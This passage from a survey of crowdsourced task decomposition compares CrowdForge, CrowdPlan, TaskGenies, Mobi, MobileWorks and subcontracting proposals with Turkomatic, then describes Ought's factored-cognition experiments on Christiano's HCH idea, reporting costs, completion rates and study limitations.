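| Whether to divide the job | Researchers | Workers |
| What the parts are | Workers | Workers |
| What to do with each part | Researchers | Workers |
| How many levels to have | Researchers | Workers |
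| How to combine the answers | Researchers | Workers |

CrowdForge needed only one good division for each article, but the risk of a bad one grows quickly when workers keep dividing. One of the five New York outlines was bad. Five is a very small sample, but if that failure rate held and mistakes were independent, a tree with two splits would have a 64% chance of avoiding a bad one, and a tree as large as the road trip's, split into threes, would have about a 2% chance.

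Headings also have a familiar form. Anyone who has used an encyclopedia knows that an article about a city might have a section on its history. A CrowdForge worker could write just "history" because the researchers had already written the next worker's instruction, which was to find one fact about the heading and give its source. The same word would be too vague as a Turkomatic subtask. CrowdForge's researchers used their instruction about 28 times in a single article, so it was worth wording carefully, whereas a Turkomatic worker wrote most instructions for a single use.

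The fixed instructions would cause trouble with the railway essay. Suppose a worker writes the headings history, cost, passengers and verdict. The first three would work well enough, but CrowdForge would also assign several people to find a fact about "verdict", with a web address to support it. A worker who noticed the problem could not change the task. The requester would have to know in advance that the essay needed a conclusion, and design another step in which somebody read the finished sections and reached one.

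These differences probably explain much of CrowdForge's better record, but the tasks also differed. New York is an easy subject to research, and a reader can enjoy a section on its neighbourhoods without having read about its history. The researchers also measured success differently, since CrowdForge's raters scored finished articles while the Turkomatic results mostly record whether workers finished what the requester asked for. The two systems were never compared on the same tasks. Smus suggested a day-by-day trip plan as a future use for CrowdForge, which would have allowed a good comparison with Turkomatic's runaway road trip task.

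## CrowdPlan and Mobi: plans one level deep and a plan shared by all

Edith Law of Carnegie Mellon University and Haoqi Zhang of Harvard led two projects in which workers made plans without building a task tree. In CrowdPlan (2011), workers broke a goal into a single list of steps and did not divide the steps further. In Mobi (2012), nobody divided the job, and all the workers edited the same plan. Mobi's workers planned day trips, so their task can be compared with the road-trip task that got out of control in Turkomatic.

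### From a mission to a list of searches

Search engines work well for people who already know what to look for, but someone who wants to live more healthily first has to work out what that involves. Law and Zhang (2011), in *Towards Large-Scale Collaborative Planning*, had Mechanical Turk workers work this out. A user entered a broad aim, called a mission, and CrowdPlan returned a list of goals with search results for each. For healthy living, the goals included stopping smoking, exercising and sleeping more. The exercise goal led to searches such as "running shoes" and "best bike routes".

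A worker first read the mission and the goals others had suggested. For $0.10, the worker then added a different goal (the decompose step) and turned it into a search query (the rewrite step). The researchers put both steps in one HIT because a second worker would have had to interpret the first worker's goal before writing a query for it. CrowdPlan collected up to ten goals this way.

In the assess step, five more workers each earned $0.10 for crossing out queries that seemed unlikely to help and commenting on the rest. They could click on a query to see what Google found. The software then filtered the queries by giving each one a removal score:

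```
removal score = n + v_n − v_p
```

Here *n* is the number of workers who rejected the query, *v_n* is the number who looked at its search results before rejecting it, and *v_p* is the number who looked at them and kept it. A rejection therefore counted double if the worker had looked at the results, and keeping a query counted only if the worker had looked. CrowdPlan removed any query that scored three or more.

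| Decisions of the five workers | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three reject without looking, two keep without looking | 3 | Removed |
| Three reject without looking, one looks and keeps, one keeps without looking | 2 | Kept |
| Two look and reject, three keep without looking | 4 | Removed |
| Two look and reject, three look and keep | 1 | Kept |

If all five workers looked, or if none did, the rule worked like an ordinary majority vote. If only two looked, they could outvote the other three. Unlike Turkomatic's voters, these workers could also try a step in the plan with one click.

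A full set of ten goals and five assessments cost $1.50 before Amazon's fee. The cost could not grow without limit, because the researchers had fixed the number of goals and no worker could split a goal further.

### Why the plans had only one level

The researchers had considered a top-down method much closer to Turkomatic's. For a Thanksgiving dinner party, some workers would name a few broad goals, such as inviting people and cooking dinner, and others would divide each into smaller ones. In a pilot, however, workers often went straight to goals that needed no further division. The researchers therefore changed the task to a kind of brainstorming, in which each worker added one concrete goal to the list.

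The paper gives no figures for the pilot, so it is hard to tell how often workers skipped the broad goals or whether better instructions would have helped. CrowdForge's workers had no trouble naming the sections of an article about New York, but they had encyclopedias as a model, whereas few people have seen a dinner party written out as a hierarchy. If workers naturally write small, concrete steps, then a system that needs them to write the middle levels of a tree gives them a harder task.

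With a flat list, each worker adds whatever seems to be missing, and nobody is responsible for the whole plan. In *TaskGenies*, Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues (2013) noticed that some of CrowdPlan's published examples contained nearly identical steps, and suggested that combining several people's contributions may make a plan less coherent.

### Testing CrowdPlan

Fourteen people, mostly recent graduates in subjects other than computer science, each supplied a life goal and a concrete task. These 28 missions ranged from "be happier" to changing the address on a car insurance policy. For each mission, ten workers rated CrowdPlan's search results from 0 (not helpful) to 3 (helpful). Half of the workers also saw the goal behind each search, and this half gave an average rating of 1.93, compared with 1.75 from those who saw only the results (p < 0.01).

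The goals helped because some results looked irrelevant without them. One search for the mission of getting outside more was "ALTA", the name of a tennis organisation, which made sense only next to the goal "take up tennis". But this comparison does not show that the plans beat an ordinary search, since both groups of workers rated results that CrowdPlan had produced.

The 14 people who had supplied the missions did compare the two, spending three minutes with a standard search engine and then three with CrowdPlan's list. Seven preferred the search engine and seven preferred CrowdPlan. Those who preferred CrowdPlan liked being shown things they had not thought of. Some of the others already knew what they wanted and could search for it directly. Everyone used the search engine first, so CrowdPlan may have looked less useful to people who had already found a good site, or more useful to people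 who had just failed to find one.

CrowdPlan also gave workers no way to find out what a user had left unsaid. The user who wanted to get outside more had been hoping for something more active in natural surroundings, but received suggestions such as gardening, birdwatching and adopting a dog.

### Plans that the owner carries out

CrowdPlan users carried out the plans themselves. Kokkalis and colleagues tested whether such plans help people get things done. In their first experiment, 280 people each listed 20 tasks, half of which had been on their to-do lists for a while. One group received an emailed plan for each task, written by Mechanical Turk workers for $0.04 per HIT. A second group received emails asking them to make their own plans, and a third received neither plans nor these requests.

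After a week, people with crowd-written plans reported finishing 47.1% of their tasks, compared with 40.0% of those asked to plan for themselves and 37.8% of those who were neither given a plan nor asked to make one. Both differences were statistically significant. The plans helped most with broad tasks, where completion rose from 29.7% without a plan to 44.3% with one. For small, well-defined tasks, it rose from 39.6% to 44.9%. Kaur, Williams and colleagues (2018) note in *Creating Better Action Plans for Writing Tasks via Vocabulary-Based Planning* that people would rather receive a plan than make one, which may be why asking people to plan achieved so little.

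Kokkalis and colleagues concluded that plans worked best when the writer needed little background knowledge, but their figures support this only weakly. Among tasks that outsiders said they could plan without more context, completion rose from 36.1% to 44.7%. Among tasks that needed more context, it rose almost as much, from 36.5% to 44.7%. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but that group had 1,721 tasks and the other had 352. Plans seemed to make little difference to tasks that outsiders called too vague (41.7% against 43.8%), although this group had only 183 tasks.

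Owners could probably fill in much of what the writers did not know. Someone with the task "call the violin teacher" knows which teacher, has the number and can ignore a useless step. A Turkomatic worker who received a step written by a stranger could do none of this. The results are therefore good evidence that untrained workers can write helpful plans, but weaker evidence that they can write subtasks for one another.

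TaskGenies had a simple way to improve the plans. Workers first rated plans for other tasks, then wrote two steps of their own before they could see and borrow other people's. In a test with ten tasks, the researchers compared this procedure with three simpler ones. About a third of the plans from the simpler procedures were spam or solved the wrong problem. One worker, asked to plan how to read the rest of a book called *The Hidden Reality*, divided the request into its separate words. Only a couple of the TaskGenies plans had such faults, and a team member who did not know which procedure had produced each plan rated the TaskGenies plans highest. Turkomatic could have used the same kind of warm-up before asking workers to divide a task.

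### Requirements that apply to the whole

The goals in a CrowdPlan list hardly affect one another, so a person can stop smoking without first deciding how to exercise. *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* (Zhang, Law and colleagues, 2012) deals with jobs whose parts do affect one another. A global constraint is a requirement on the finished result as a whole. An essay may need a consistent tone, a fixed length and a balanced view of the subject, and a day trip has to fit into one day.

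Mobi's designers argued that jobs such as planning an itinerary do not suit divide and conquer, the method of splitting a problem, solving the parts separately and combining the answers. In an itinerary, an extra hour at a museum leaves an hour less for everything else, and moving lunch across town changes the travel time before and after it. Each part may be good by itself, yet the whole may be impossible. If three workers each plan a third of a nine-hour day, and each runs half an hour over, the trip takes ten and a half hours. Nobody sees the problem until someone puts the parts together, and that person then has to cut activities that other workers have already chosen.

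Zhang and colleagues also doubted that people plan from the top down. They cite an earlier experiment in which people planning a day's errands started with details, noticed that several errands were close together, rethought the whole day, and then returned to the details. Workers in the CrowdPlan pilot also started with details. A task tree makes it difficult to rethink the whole plan, because a worker who notices something useful in one branch cannot change another.

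### One itinerary for everyone

In Mobi, every worker saw the same page, with a list of ideas, the current itinerary with times, and a map of the route. Workers could add an activity, change its length, move it, remove it or leave a note. Each change appeared immediately in the shared plan, and there were no subtasks or merges.

The traveller described the trip in ordinary language and could add requirements in a fixed form, such as at most two museum visits or at least two hours of "cool art". The traveller could choose any categories. When workers added an activity, they marked which categories it belonged to and how long it would take. The software used these labels to count museum visits and add up hours, so it didn't have to interpret the activities themselves. It also calculated travel times and checked that the trip fitted the time available.

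When the itinerary broke one of these requirements, the software added an item to a to-do list at the top of the page, explaining the problem and suggesting a fix. If a worker added a three-hour show that made the day too long, the warning appeared immediately, and that worker or the next could shorten something else. The checks relied on workers' labels, so a car park wrongly labelled as cool art would still have counted as cool art.

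The method would be less useful for the essay on the railway station, because software could not check whether the verdict followed from the figures. It could still count the words and, if workers labelled each paragraph "for" or "against", check that both sides had equal space.

### Eight trips with and without the to-do list

Zhang and colleagues wrote requests for day trips in eight large American cities and posted each one twice, once with the to-do list and once without it. They admitted only workers in the United States with an approval rating of at least 95%, and paid them 15 cents for any change, however small. Each trip stayed open for up to four days.

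| Average number of HITs | With to-do list | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Until the itinerary first met all the traveller's countable requirements | 16.5 | 39.5 |
| Until it also fitted the time available | 22.5 | 45.4 |
| To meet a countable requirement, counted from when it was set or last broken | 5.6 | 10.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant. At 15 cents per HIT, a complete, workable itinerary cost about $3.38 with the list and $6.81 without it. The true difference is larger, because some itineraries made without the list never met every requirement, and the researchers counted only the HITs done on these before the experiment ended. All eight itineraries made with the list met the countable requirements.

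The researchers gave full details for four of the trips planned with the list:

| City | Workers | Activities in the itinerary | HITs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 17 | 11 | 64 | $9.60 |
| Chicago | 15 | 10 | 31 | $4.65 |
| Las Vegas | 16 | 11 | 47 | $7.05 |
| Washington | 21 | 13 | 50 | $7.50 |

These trips cost more than $3.38 partly because work continued after the itineraries had met every requirement. The to-do list then showed a prompt to keep improving the plan, and workers earned 15 cents each time they did. They made 193 changes to the New York itinerary, or about 18 per activity. Mobi had no stopping rule like Turkomatic's pricing question, so a requester had to decide when the trip was good enough.

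Workers built on each other's ideas, and 72% of their edits to existing suggestions changed something another person had written. Most edits to activities, however, only changed the activity's duration. A few workers stretched one contribution over three HITs to earn three payments. Others left suggestions half finished, but later workers ignored, completed or removed them. One person's poor work therefore did not hold up the rest of the planning, whereas in Turkomatic a bad subtask could block everything that depended on it.

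The experiment shows that the to-do list helped, but it does not show that a shared plan works better than a divided one, because workers shared the itinerary in both versions. Without the list, workers often missed problems even with everything in view. In the Chicago itinerary, someone broke a requirement that had already been met, and the problem remained for a long time.

### What the travellers thought

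Zhang and colleagues then recruited people who were about to visit a large American city, and reported answers from ten of them. Each had access to Mobi for over a week and received $30. On average, they rated how much they expected to enjoy the suggested activities at 4.03 out of 5, and all ten said the itinerary met most or all of their requirements. Seven said they would be likely to use Mobi again. Three had followed the itinerary or used some of its ideas on their trip.

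Most of the travellers left the work to the crowd. Only two checked on it often, and seven never changed their request or added a note. Turkomatic's essay and list of department chairs needed far more supervision. However, the study had no comparison group, and the travellers may have been easier to please because they had not paid for the plans.

The travellers' complaints were mostly about things they had not thought to mention. One thought the plan packed far too much into a single day, another had not expected to travel so much between uptown and downtown, and a third was too young to drink the wine in the plan. As a test, the researchers added two travellers' complaints to the to-do list. Within a few HITs, workers had removed the activities that caused the problems, rearranged the meals, and replaced a downtown concert with a Broadway show in midtown.

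Mobi's workers could keep the parts of the itinerary that still fitted and change the rest, whereas editing a task in Turkomatic discarded everything below it in the tree.

### Comparing Mobi with the road trip

Mobi did much better than Turkomatic on trips, but several differences other than the shared plan could explain this. Zhang and colleagues asked for one day in one city, with requirements that software could count. A road trip has more places to stay, longer distances and less obvious limits. Mobi's workers earned 15 cents for any edit they chose, while Turkomatic's earned 5 or 20 cents for a particular step, even if it was badly described. Turkomatic also relied on workers to notice mistakes that Mobi's software could catch. The published results include only one road trip, compared with eight day trips.

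Mobi made some of Turkomatic's failures impossible. A worker who thought dinner needed more research could leave a note but could not create new tasks for others, so the job could not grow into a huge tree of tasks. The original request was also one click away in every HIT. A fair test would give the same day trips, pay and automatic checks to workers who divided the day into separate tasks and to workers who worked on one shared plan.

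A later study, *Herding the Crowd* (Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017), suggests that the checks matter a great deal. It describes Mobi's to-do list as a primitive automated planner and presents AI-MIX, a system with a stronger one. When a worker suggested a place to visit, AI-MIX added questions about how to get there, what it cost and when it was open. The researchers reused six of Mobi's cities and compared this version with one that checked only time and cost.

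They thought the extra items made the New York plan more detailed, but they judged this themselves and for only one city. After two days, neither version had produced a finished itinerary. An average of 10.5 items remained open with the stronger planner and 3.8 with the simpler one. Software can evidently add work faster than people complete it, as Turkomatic's workers also did.

### Passing constraints down the tree

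A defender of decomposition could reply to Zhang and colleagues that the worker who divides a task can give each subtask a share of the global constraints. Suppose a traveller has nine hours and $150 for a day in New York and wants to see two museums. The worker who divides the day could write, "Plan 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in lower Manhattan. Include one museum, spend no more than $50, and finish near City Hall." The next worker can follow this without seeing the plan for the afternoon. If all the workers keep to their limits, the whole day will meet the traveller's constraints.

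Time, money and word counts are easy to divide like this. But the worker who sets the limits has to guess before anyone has looked up prices or opening hours. If the morning costs only $20 of its $50, nobody can spend the other $30 on a better show in the evening. The two best museums may also both be open only in the afternoon. Some constraints cannot be divided. Telling every writer to be formal may give an essay a consistent tone, but its balance depends on all the sections together, so someone still has to read them.

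The other option is to show every worker all the constraints and the plan so far, which takes time to read. As an illustration, suppose the constraints take up 120 words, each activity adds 20, and *n* workers add one activity each after reading everything already there. The number of words they read in total is:

```
120n + 20 × n(n − 1)/2
```

For ten activities, this comes to 2,100 words, or just under nine minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. For 55 activities, it comes to 36,300 words, or about two and a half hours. The longer plan has five and a half times as many activities but takes 17 times as much reading, because more people read it and each has more to read.

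Mobi's workers had to read too, but several things reduced the effort. Their itineraries had only about ten activities, and the to-do list showed them the problems. Many workers also came back. The 17 people who planned the New York trip did almost four HITs each, so they often knew the plan already. In Zhang's 8-puzzle experiment, a short message from the previous worker was enough, but workers could see the whole board at a glance. A two-week tour with a hundred stops would be too large to take in that way, and a short message would not be enough.

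Zhang and colleagues suggested combining shared plans with workflows for jobs that are hard to decompose. For a long tour, one worker might divide the trip by city and set a budget and number of nights for each city. A separate group could then share an itinerary for each city. The groups would have little to read, but someone would need the authority to move a night from one city to another.

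## MobileWorks and subcontracting: paying workers to manage and divide work

Turkomatic paid workers a flat fee for dividing a task, which gave them little reason to do it well. Two other designs gave some workers a larger stake in the result. MobileWorks, a crowdsourcing company that Turkomatic's Anand Kulkarni co-founded, promoted its best workers to manage others. *Subcontracting Microwork* (Morris, Bigham and colleagues, 2017), which Kulkarni co-authored, proposed letting a worker accept a HIT and pass some of the work to other people.

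### What the managers did

*MobileWorks* (Kulkarni, Gutheim and colleagues, 2012) presented the system of the company MobileWorks as a way of designing for quality. Much of the detail here comes from *Beyond AMT* (Vakharia and Lease, 2013), which compared seven alternatives to Mechanical Turk. MobileWorks had its own workforce, at first mainly from developing countries such as India, Jamaica and Pakistan. Its software assigned tasks to workers based on their accuracy and the skills tests they had passed.

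Managers recruited and trained new workers, and experienced workers checked the work of people who might join them as experts. Managers also looked for problems in the tasks that requesters had written and settled disagreements about answers. Anyone who thought the majority answer was wrong could ask a manager to review it. When workers reported that a question was difficult, a manager chose the final answer.

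Vakharia and Lease describe the managers as supervising work that somebody else had already broken into tasks. A manager might notice that a task was confusing or too large, but Vakharia and Lease do not indicate that the manager could replace it with smaller ones. Requesters who connected their own software to MobileWorks could choose from several ready-made workflows, such as giving the same task to several workers or having workers build on each other's answers.

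The company had also stopped letting requesters post tasks themselves. It thought requesters should not design short tasks and deal directly with the workers who did them. Clients could instead email small projects to MobileWorks, which would find someone suitable. This took the design work away from inexperienced requesters, but Vakharia and Lease do not say who did it instead.

### Pay and results at MobileWorks

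MobileWorks set the price of a task from its average completion time and a target hourly wage for the worker's region. For example, if the target is $2.40 an hour, a task that takes two and a half minutes on average pays ten cents. Someone who finishes it in a minute and a half earns $4 an hour, so faster workers still earn more. Workers whose accuracy was below 80% received only three-quarters of the price, or $1.80 an hour at average speed in this example. If a task took much longer than expected, the company asked the requester to approve a new price before work continued.

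These rules would be hard to apply to decompositions. MobileWorks measured accuracy by how often a worker agreed with the majority, which makes sense for reading a scanned word. But three people could divide the railway essay in three good ways with no subtask in common, so there would be no majority to compare them with. A manager could judge the plans, but would need to know what the requester wanted.

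Vakharia and Lease do not report managers' pay, so it is unclear whether managers earned more when their workers did well. Ordinary workers could aim for promotion, and a manager who trained a careless recruit might later have to deal with that person's mistakes. These incentives could encourage careful work without a bonus, but their existence does not show that they did.

The company reported that no task had ever gone unfinished for lack of workers, whereas Turkomatic's essay on mistakes ended in starvation. But MobileWorks also chose which tasks its workers saw, gave priority to those that needed attention, and set prices by the time required. Any of these practices could have kept the work moving even without managers. Vakharia and Lease compared the platforms' features but left measuring performance to future research.

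Kulkarni also argued that good pay improved the work. In Xconomy's *Can Crowdsourcing Make a Dent in Unemployment?* (2011), he said that people who earned a fair wage were "much less likely to spam you". This was a founder's opinion of his own company's policy, and it was about workers in general, not managers.

### Three kinds of subcontracting

Morris and colleagues call the person who accepts a HIT the primary worker and anyone who helps with it a secondary worker. They propose three ways for the two to share the work, only some of which involve dividing it.

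In real-time assistance, the primary worker gets live help through chat, video or a shared screen. For example, a blind worker might be halfway through a HIT and find a picture with no description. At present that worker may have to abandon the HIT without pay, but a helper could describe the picture in a few seconds. The task is not divided, and the primary worker still submits it.

Task management is closer to Turkomatic. The primary worker divides a complex task among other workers, checks their work and combines it, whereas Turkomatic usually had different workers divide the task and merge the answers. Having to merge the parts gives the primary worker a good reason to make sure they won't overlap.

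Task improvement means changing the task itself. A primary worker could clarify the instructions, repair a faulty form, or add, remove or merge subtasks before others start. Morris and colleagues cite Turkomatic as an example of workers designing a workflow, and suggest giving the role to a smaller group of skilled workers. They also expect some changes to need the requester's approval, since a worker who rewrites an unclear instruction may misstate what the requester wants.

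The researchers did not build any of these systems. Mechanical Turk had no means of subcontracting, so they posted two HITs that imitated parts of the idea.

### Two simulated tasks

For the task-improvement HIT, 100 workers each opened another requester's HIT in a separate browser tab and listed its subject, the skills it needed and anything that might exclude workers with disabilities. Workers earned $0.95 for just under five minutes of work on average, or about $11 an hour. They reported that 76% of the HITs they examined contained visual material that a blind person could not use, and that 13% required listening to audio.

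All 100 workers finished, so people were willing to write such labels for this price. The researchers did not check whether the labels were correct, and nobody used them to choose or improve a task. Ninety-five cents is far more than most HITs paid. A requester could justify that price for a batch of 10,000 similar HITs, because one label would serve them all, but labeling a subtask written for a single use would cost more than paying a worker to do it.

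The task-management HIT had three parts: captioning a one-minute video, writing a 100-word response to it, and recording oneself reading the response aloud. The 200 participants had to do at least one part and could mark the others for somebody else. Each received $0.50, plus a bonus for each part they did. The researchers randomly set the bonus at $0.50, $1 or $2 per part.

| Part | Workers who wanted to pass it on |
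|---|---|
| Captioning the video | 11% |
| Writing the response | 23% |
| Recording the response | 65% |

Altogether, 72% of the workers chose to pass on at least one part. Without the recording, which needed a microphone, at most 34% would have done so. Larger bonuses made no statistically significant difference to any of the three choices, perhaps because a worker with no microphone cannot make a recording whatever the bonus. Money still accounted for 64% of the reasons workers gave for keeping a part and 38% of their reasons for passing one on, where the usual complaint was that the part would take too long for the pay.

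Morris and colleagues conclude that many workers are interested in subcontracting, but their participants only had to say which parts of a task they did not want. The researchers had already divided the task, and participants didn't have to write instructions, find and pay another worker, or check the result. A participant who passed on a part lost only the bonus for it, as if skipping an optional question. The experiment shows that people want to avoid some parts of a job, particularly those they lack the equipment for, but it did not test whether they can divide a job or would accept responsibility for somebody else's work.

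### What the person who divides the task earns

The researchers suggest several ways to pay for subcontracting. The two workers could negotiate, or the platform could fix each person's share. Some people might also help without pay, to build a reputation or because they care about the cause.

One of their examples of a fixed share gives a live helper half of the HIT's wage, multiplied by the fraction of the time the helper spent helping. On a $1.00 HIT that takes 20 minutes, five minutes of help would earn 12.5 cents. That is $1.50 an hour, half the HIT's rate of $3, even though the primary worker asked for help because the helper could do something the primary worker could not.

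Passing on whole parts raises a different problem. Suppose a primary worker accepts a $1.00 task and pays three people $0.25 each to do its parts. The remaining $0.25 has to cover dividing the task, explaining the parts and merging the answers. In Turkomatic, a worker could earn $0.20 for the division alone, and the requester paid for the merge separately. The subcontracting worker therefore does at least two jobs for five cents more, and also takes on the risk that a part will go wrong:

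| What happens after the division | Turkomatic worker who divided | Subcontracting worker |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts are usable | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| One part has to be bought again | $0.20 | $0.00 |
| Two parts have to be bought again | $0.20 | −$0.25 |
| The requester rejects the finished task | $0.20 | −$0.75 |

The last row assumes that the requester had already approved the Turkomatic division as a separate HIT, and that the subcontracting worker had paid for each part once. A worker earning $2 an hour would need more than 22 minutes of other work to earn back a 75-cent loss. If the primary worker also had to pay the 20% fee that Amazon charged requesters, each part would cost 30 cents and the margin would shrink to ten cents.

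The risk gives the primary worker a reason to write clearly. Suppose, as before, that a careful division takes six minutes, a vague one takes one minute, and merging takes three minutes either way. Suppose also that 5% of parts have to be bought again after careful instructions and 30% after vague ones, and that the replacement is always usable. The careful worker then earns about 21 cents on average for nine minutes of work, or $1.42 an hour, while the careless worker earns 2.5 cents for four minutes, or 38 cents an hour. Under Turkomatic's flat fee, the careless worker earned $12 an hour and the careful worker $2.

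This depends on how often vague instructions fail. With the same times and prices, writing vague instructions would still pay better if fewer than about 21% of the parts had to be bought again. It would therefore stay profitable if secondary workers guessed correctly what the instructions meant.

The primary worker is often better off doing the whole task alone. If each of the three parts takes five minutes, one person can finish the task in 15 minutes and earn $4 an hour. Subcontracting all three parts earns the primary worker a higher hourly rate only if dividing the task, explaining the parts and merging the results take less than 3.75 minutes in total. Subcontracting makes more sense when the primary worker cannot do one of the parts, as with the missing microphones, or when the same instructions can be reused for many similar tasks.

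### Responsibility for bad instructions

In Turkomatic, workers could easily blame the requester for instructions that another worker had written. Morris and colleagues suggest telling secondary workers when a task comes from a primary worker, which could protect requesters from undeserved bad reviews. The primary worker could also bear the damage to their reputation if the finished work was poor.

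Secondary workers would still need protection from the primary worker. If a vague instruction like "write about the costs" results in a useless paragraph, the primary worker can save 25 cents by rejecting it and blaming the writer. One proposal would discourage this by giving the primary worker two ratings, one from the requester for the finished work and one from the secondary workers for being a fair employer.

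Some faults would start with the requester. One of the supervised Turkomatic runs, for example, lacked an instruction not to copy from Wikipedia. If a primary worker had passed on a request for an essay without that instruction, a secondary worker might have copied an article. The requester might then have rejected the whole essay, and the primary worker would have lost 75 cents.

Freelancers on larger platforms already work under a version of this arrangement. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Do platforms connect clients directly to providers?* (2015) describes preliminary findings from interviews with more than a hundred online freelancers. Some contractors split a large project, found a suitable person for each part, supervised the work and put the results together for the client. One woman in the Philippines hired local people to make rough transcripts, which she then proofread and edited.

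Good reviews brought these contractors new clients, so they had a strong reason to deliver good work. Some would do a job themselves if a subcontractor failed. The contractors had long-standing public profiles to protect and often chose whom to hire, while Turkomatic's workers were strangers who might never work for the same requester again. The interviews are the best evidence here that workers will divide jobs without being told to, although the researchers did not measure how well they divided them.

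### Lower pay down the chain

In Turkomatic, each extra split increased the requester's bill. With subcontracting, the requester pays a fixed price, say $1.00, however many times workers divide the task, and the cost of each split comes out of workers' wages. If every person who divides a task keeps a quarter of its price, the people who do the parts share 75 cents after one level of splitting, 56 cents after two and 42 cents after three. If each split creates three equal parts, each part pays 25 cents at the first level, about six cents at the second and about two cents at the third. Repeated splitting may well leave tasks that pay too little to attract workers.

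A primary worker could also repost the $1.00 task unchanged for 60 cents and keep 40 cents for a minute's work, without writing instructions or merging results. A freelancer in Malaysia told the Oxford interviewers that she and her employer had bid for the same project, and that the employer won it and passed it to her for a lower fee. Such intermediaries can be useful if they know whom to hire or guarantee the result, but the client sees only the intermediary's profile and cannot tell how much of the money reaches the person doing the work.

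Morris and colleagues wanted platforms to check for tasks reposted unchanged and to let workers report unfair pay. They also warned that subcontracting could produce tasks even smaller and duller than those already on the market. They left open what should happen to the secondary workers' pay if the primary worker abandoned the task partway through.

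## Ought's experiments: factored cognition with human participants

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, divided questions among people to find out whether they could do hard thinking in small pieces, whereas requesters on Mechanical Turk divided jobs among strangers to get them done. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who had worked at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to Open Philanthropy, an early funder. Its experiments tested an assumption behind a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also gave Ought money.

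### Humans consulting HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), an essay he first posted in 2016, Christiano imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano called this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH":

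```
HCH(question) = Hugh's answer, if he can put further questions to HCH
```

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether the town should reopen its railway station. He might ask HCH what reopening would cost and how many people would use the trains. The copy who gets the cost question might ask two more, about repairing the track and running the trains, while copies who get easy questions answer them directly. The questions form a tree like Turkomatic's, except that whoever divides a question also combines the answers. In Turkomatic, the person who wrote the subtasks had usually left before the answers were ready to combine.

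The definition doesn't guarantee that the questions end. One commenter on the essay pointed out that if Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the result is an endless chain of copies who do no work, much like cycling in Turkomatic. The definition then doesn't determine the answer either. If Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, a machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" both fit the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions in such cases, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

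Another commenter asked what HCH could achieve with ten levels if each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions. A full tree of that size has about 1.1 billion people, who together do three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and reach general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. If the tree reached general relativity, nobody in it would understand the theory, so the knowledge would have to be in the questions and answers people passed to each other.

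Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. Since nobody can copy Hugh, practical versions replace the copies with software. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the same algorithm. In another, an algorithm learns to give the answers a person rates most highly, and the person can consult the algorithm before rating them.

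Versions like these might help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check alone. Suppose a person answers questions with the help of two copies of an AI model that imitates a person. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole group, give the person two copies of the new model, and repeat. If every imitation were perfect, the answers would match those of a tree of three people in the first round, seven in the second and 2,047 in the tenth, even though the person only ever consults two copies. Real imitations would contain errors, which could build up over the rounds. Christiano did not know whether such systems would be as capable as the algorithms inside them, and he expected a more cautious person to make the system safer but less capable.

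The method also fails if people cannot divide hard questions into pieces that someone with little context can answer. Ought set out to test whether they can, using human participants because the AI models of the time could not do the work.

### Ninety seconds per question

Ought built a web application called Mosaic, in which each question had its own workspace. A participant who opened a workspace could write notes, answer the question or ask subquestions, each of which got its own workspace. Participants saw only their current workspace, not the rest of the tree. They could also pass on a pointer, a link to a longer text, so that someone could ask about a book without copying it.

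By July 2018, Ought had done only informal trials with single users (Ought, 2018). In its next update, Ought (2018) reported that it had run seven one-hour group sessions by the end of December. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations, for a total of about 50 participant-hours. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They worked under time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace, in every session except the last. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need all 90 seconds to read 360 words, leaving no time to think or write.

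The groups solved only a few of the questions. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, or about 12 times as long. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, but the sessions ended after an hour. It judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and suspected that the experiments had not yet reached the difficult part.

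Even that cautious reading depends on what Ought expected to happen with more time, since it did not publish a success rate. The participants were also unusually well prepared, with advantages that Turkomatic's workers lacked. Stuhlmüller confirmed that the early experiments used people who knew the research behind them. They discussed strategy in a chat, and many came back for later sessions.

Ought responded to the slow progress in two ways. It thought the 90-second limit made people frantic, so it proposed limiting the amount of text instead, for instance to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It also added "oracles", participants with full information and unlimited time who answered the subquestions that Ought thought a group could obviously handle. Oracles save hours of routine work, but a tree that uses them doesn't test whether a group could answer those subquestions.

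### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought also ran an experiment called Relay, which Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Each person worked for ten minutes and then handed over to the next, who saw the problem, the code so far and a shared document of notes. The volunteers had no task tree unless they chose to write a list of subtasks in the notes.

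The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours on Relay, or 12 hours for every problem solved, including time on problems they never finished. The average problem received only about 70 minutes of work. According to Ought, there were 281 turns, an average of seven per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five. Many might have remained unsolved even if one person had spent the same amount of time on them.

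In the longest attempt, 41 players took turns on one problem, so a shortage of total time does not explain its failure. The players made good progress, but one line of the program treated the first digit of a number incorrectly. Nobody found the error because ten minutes was too short for a player to understand the code and search it. On another problem, the answer after 13 attempts was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million, which still counted as a failure.

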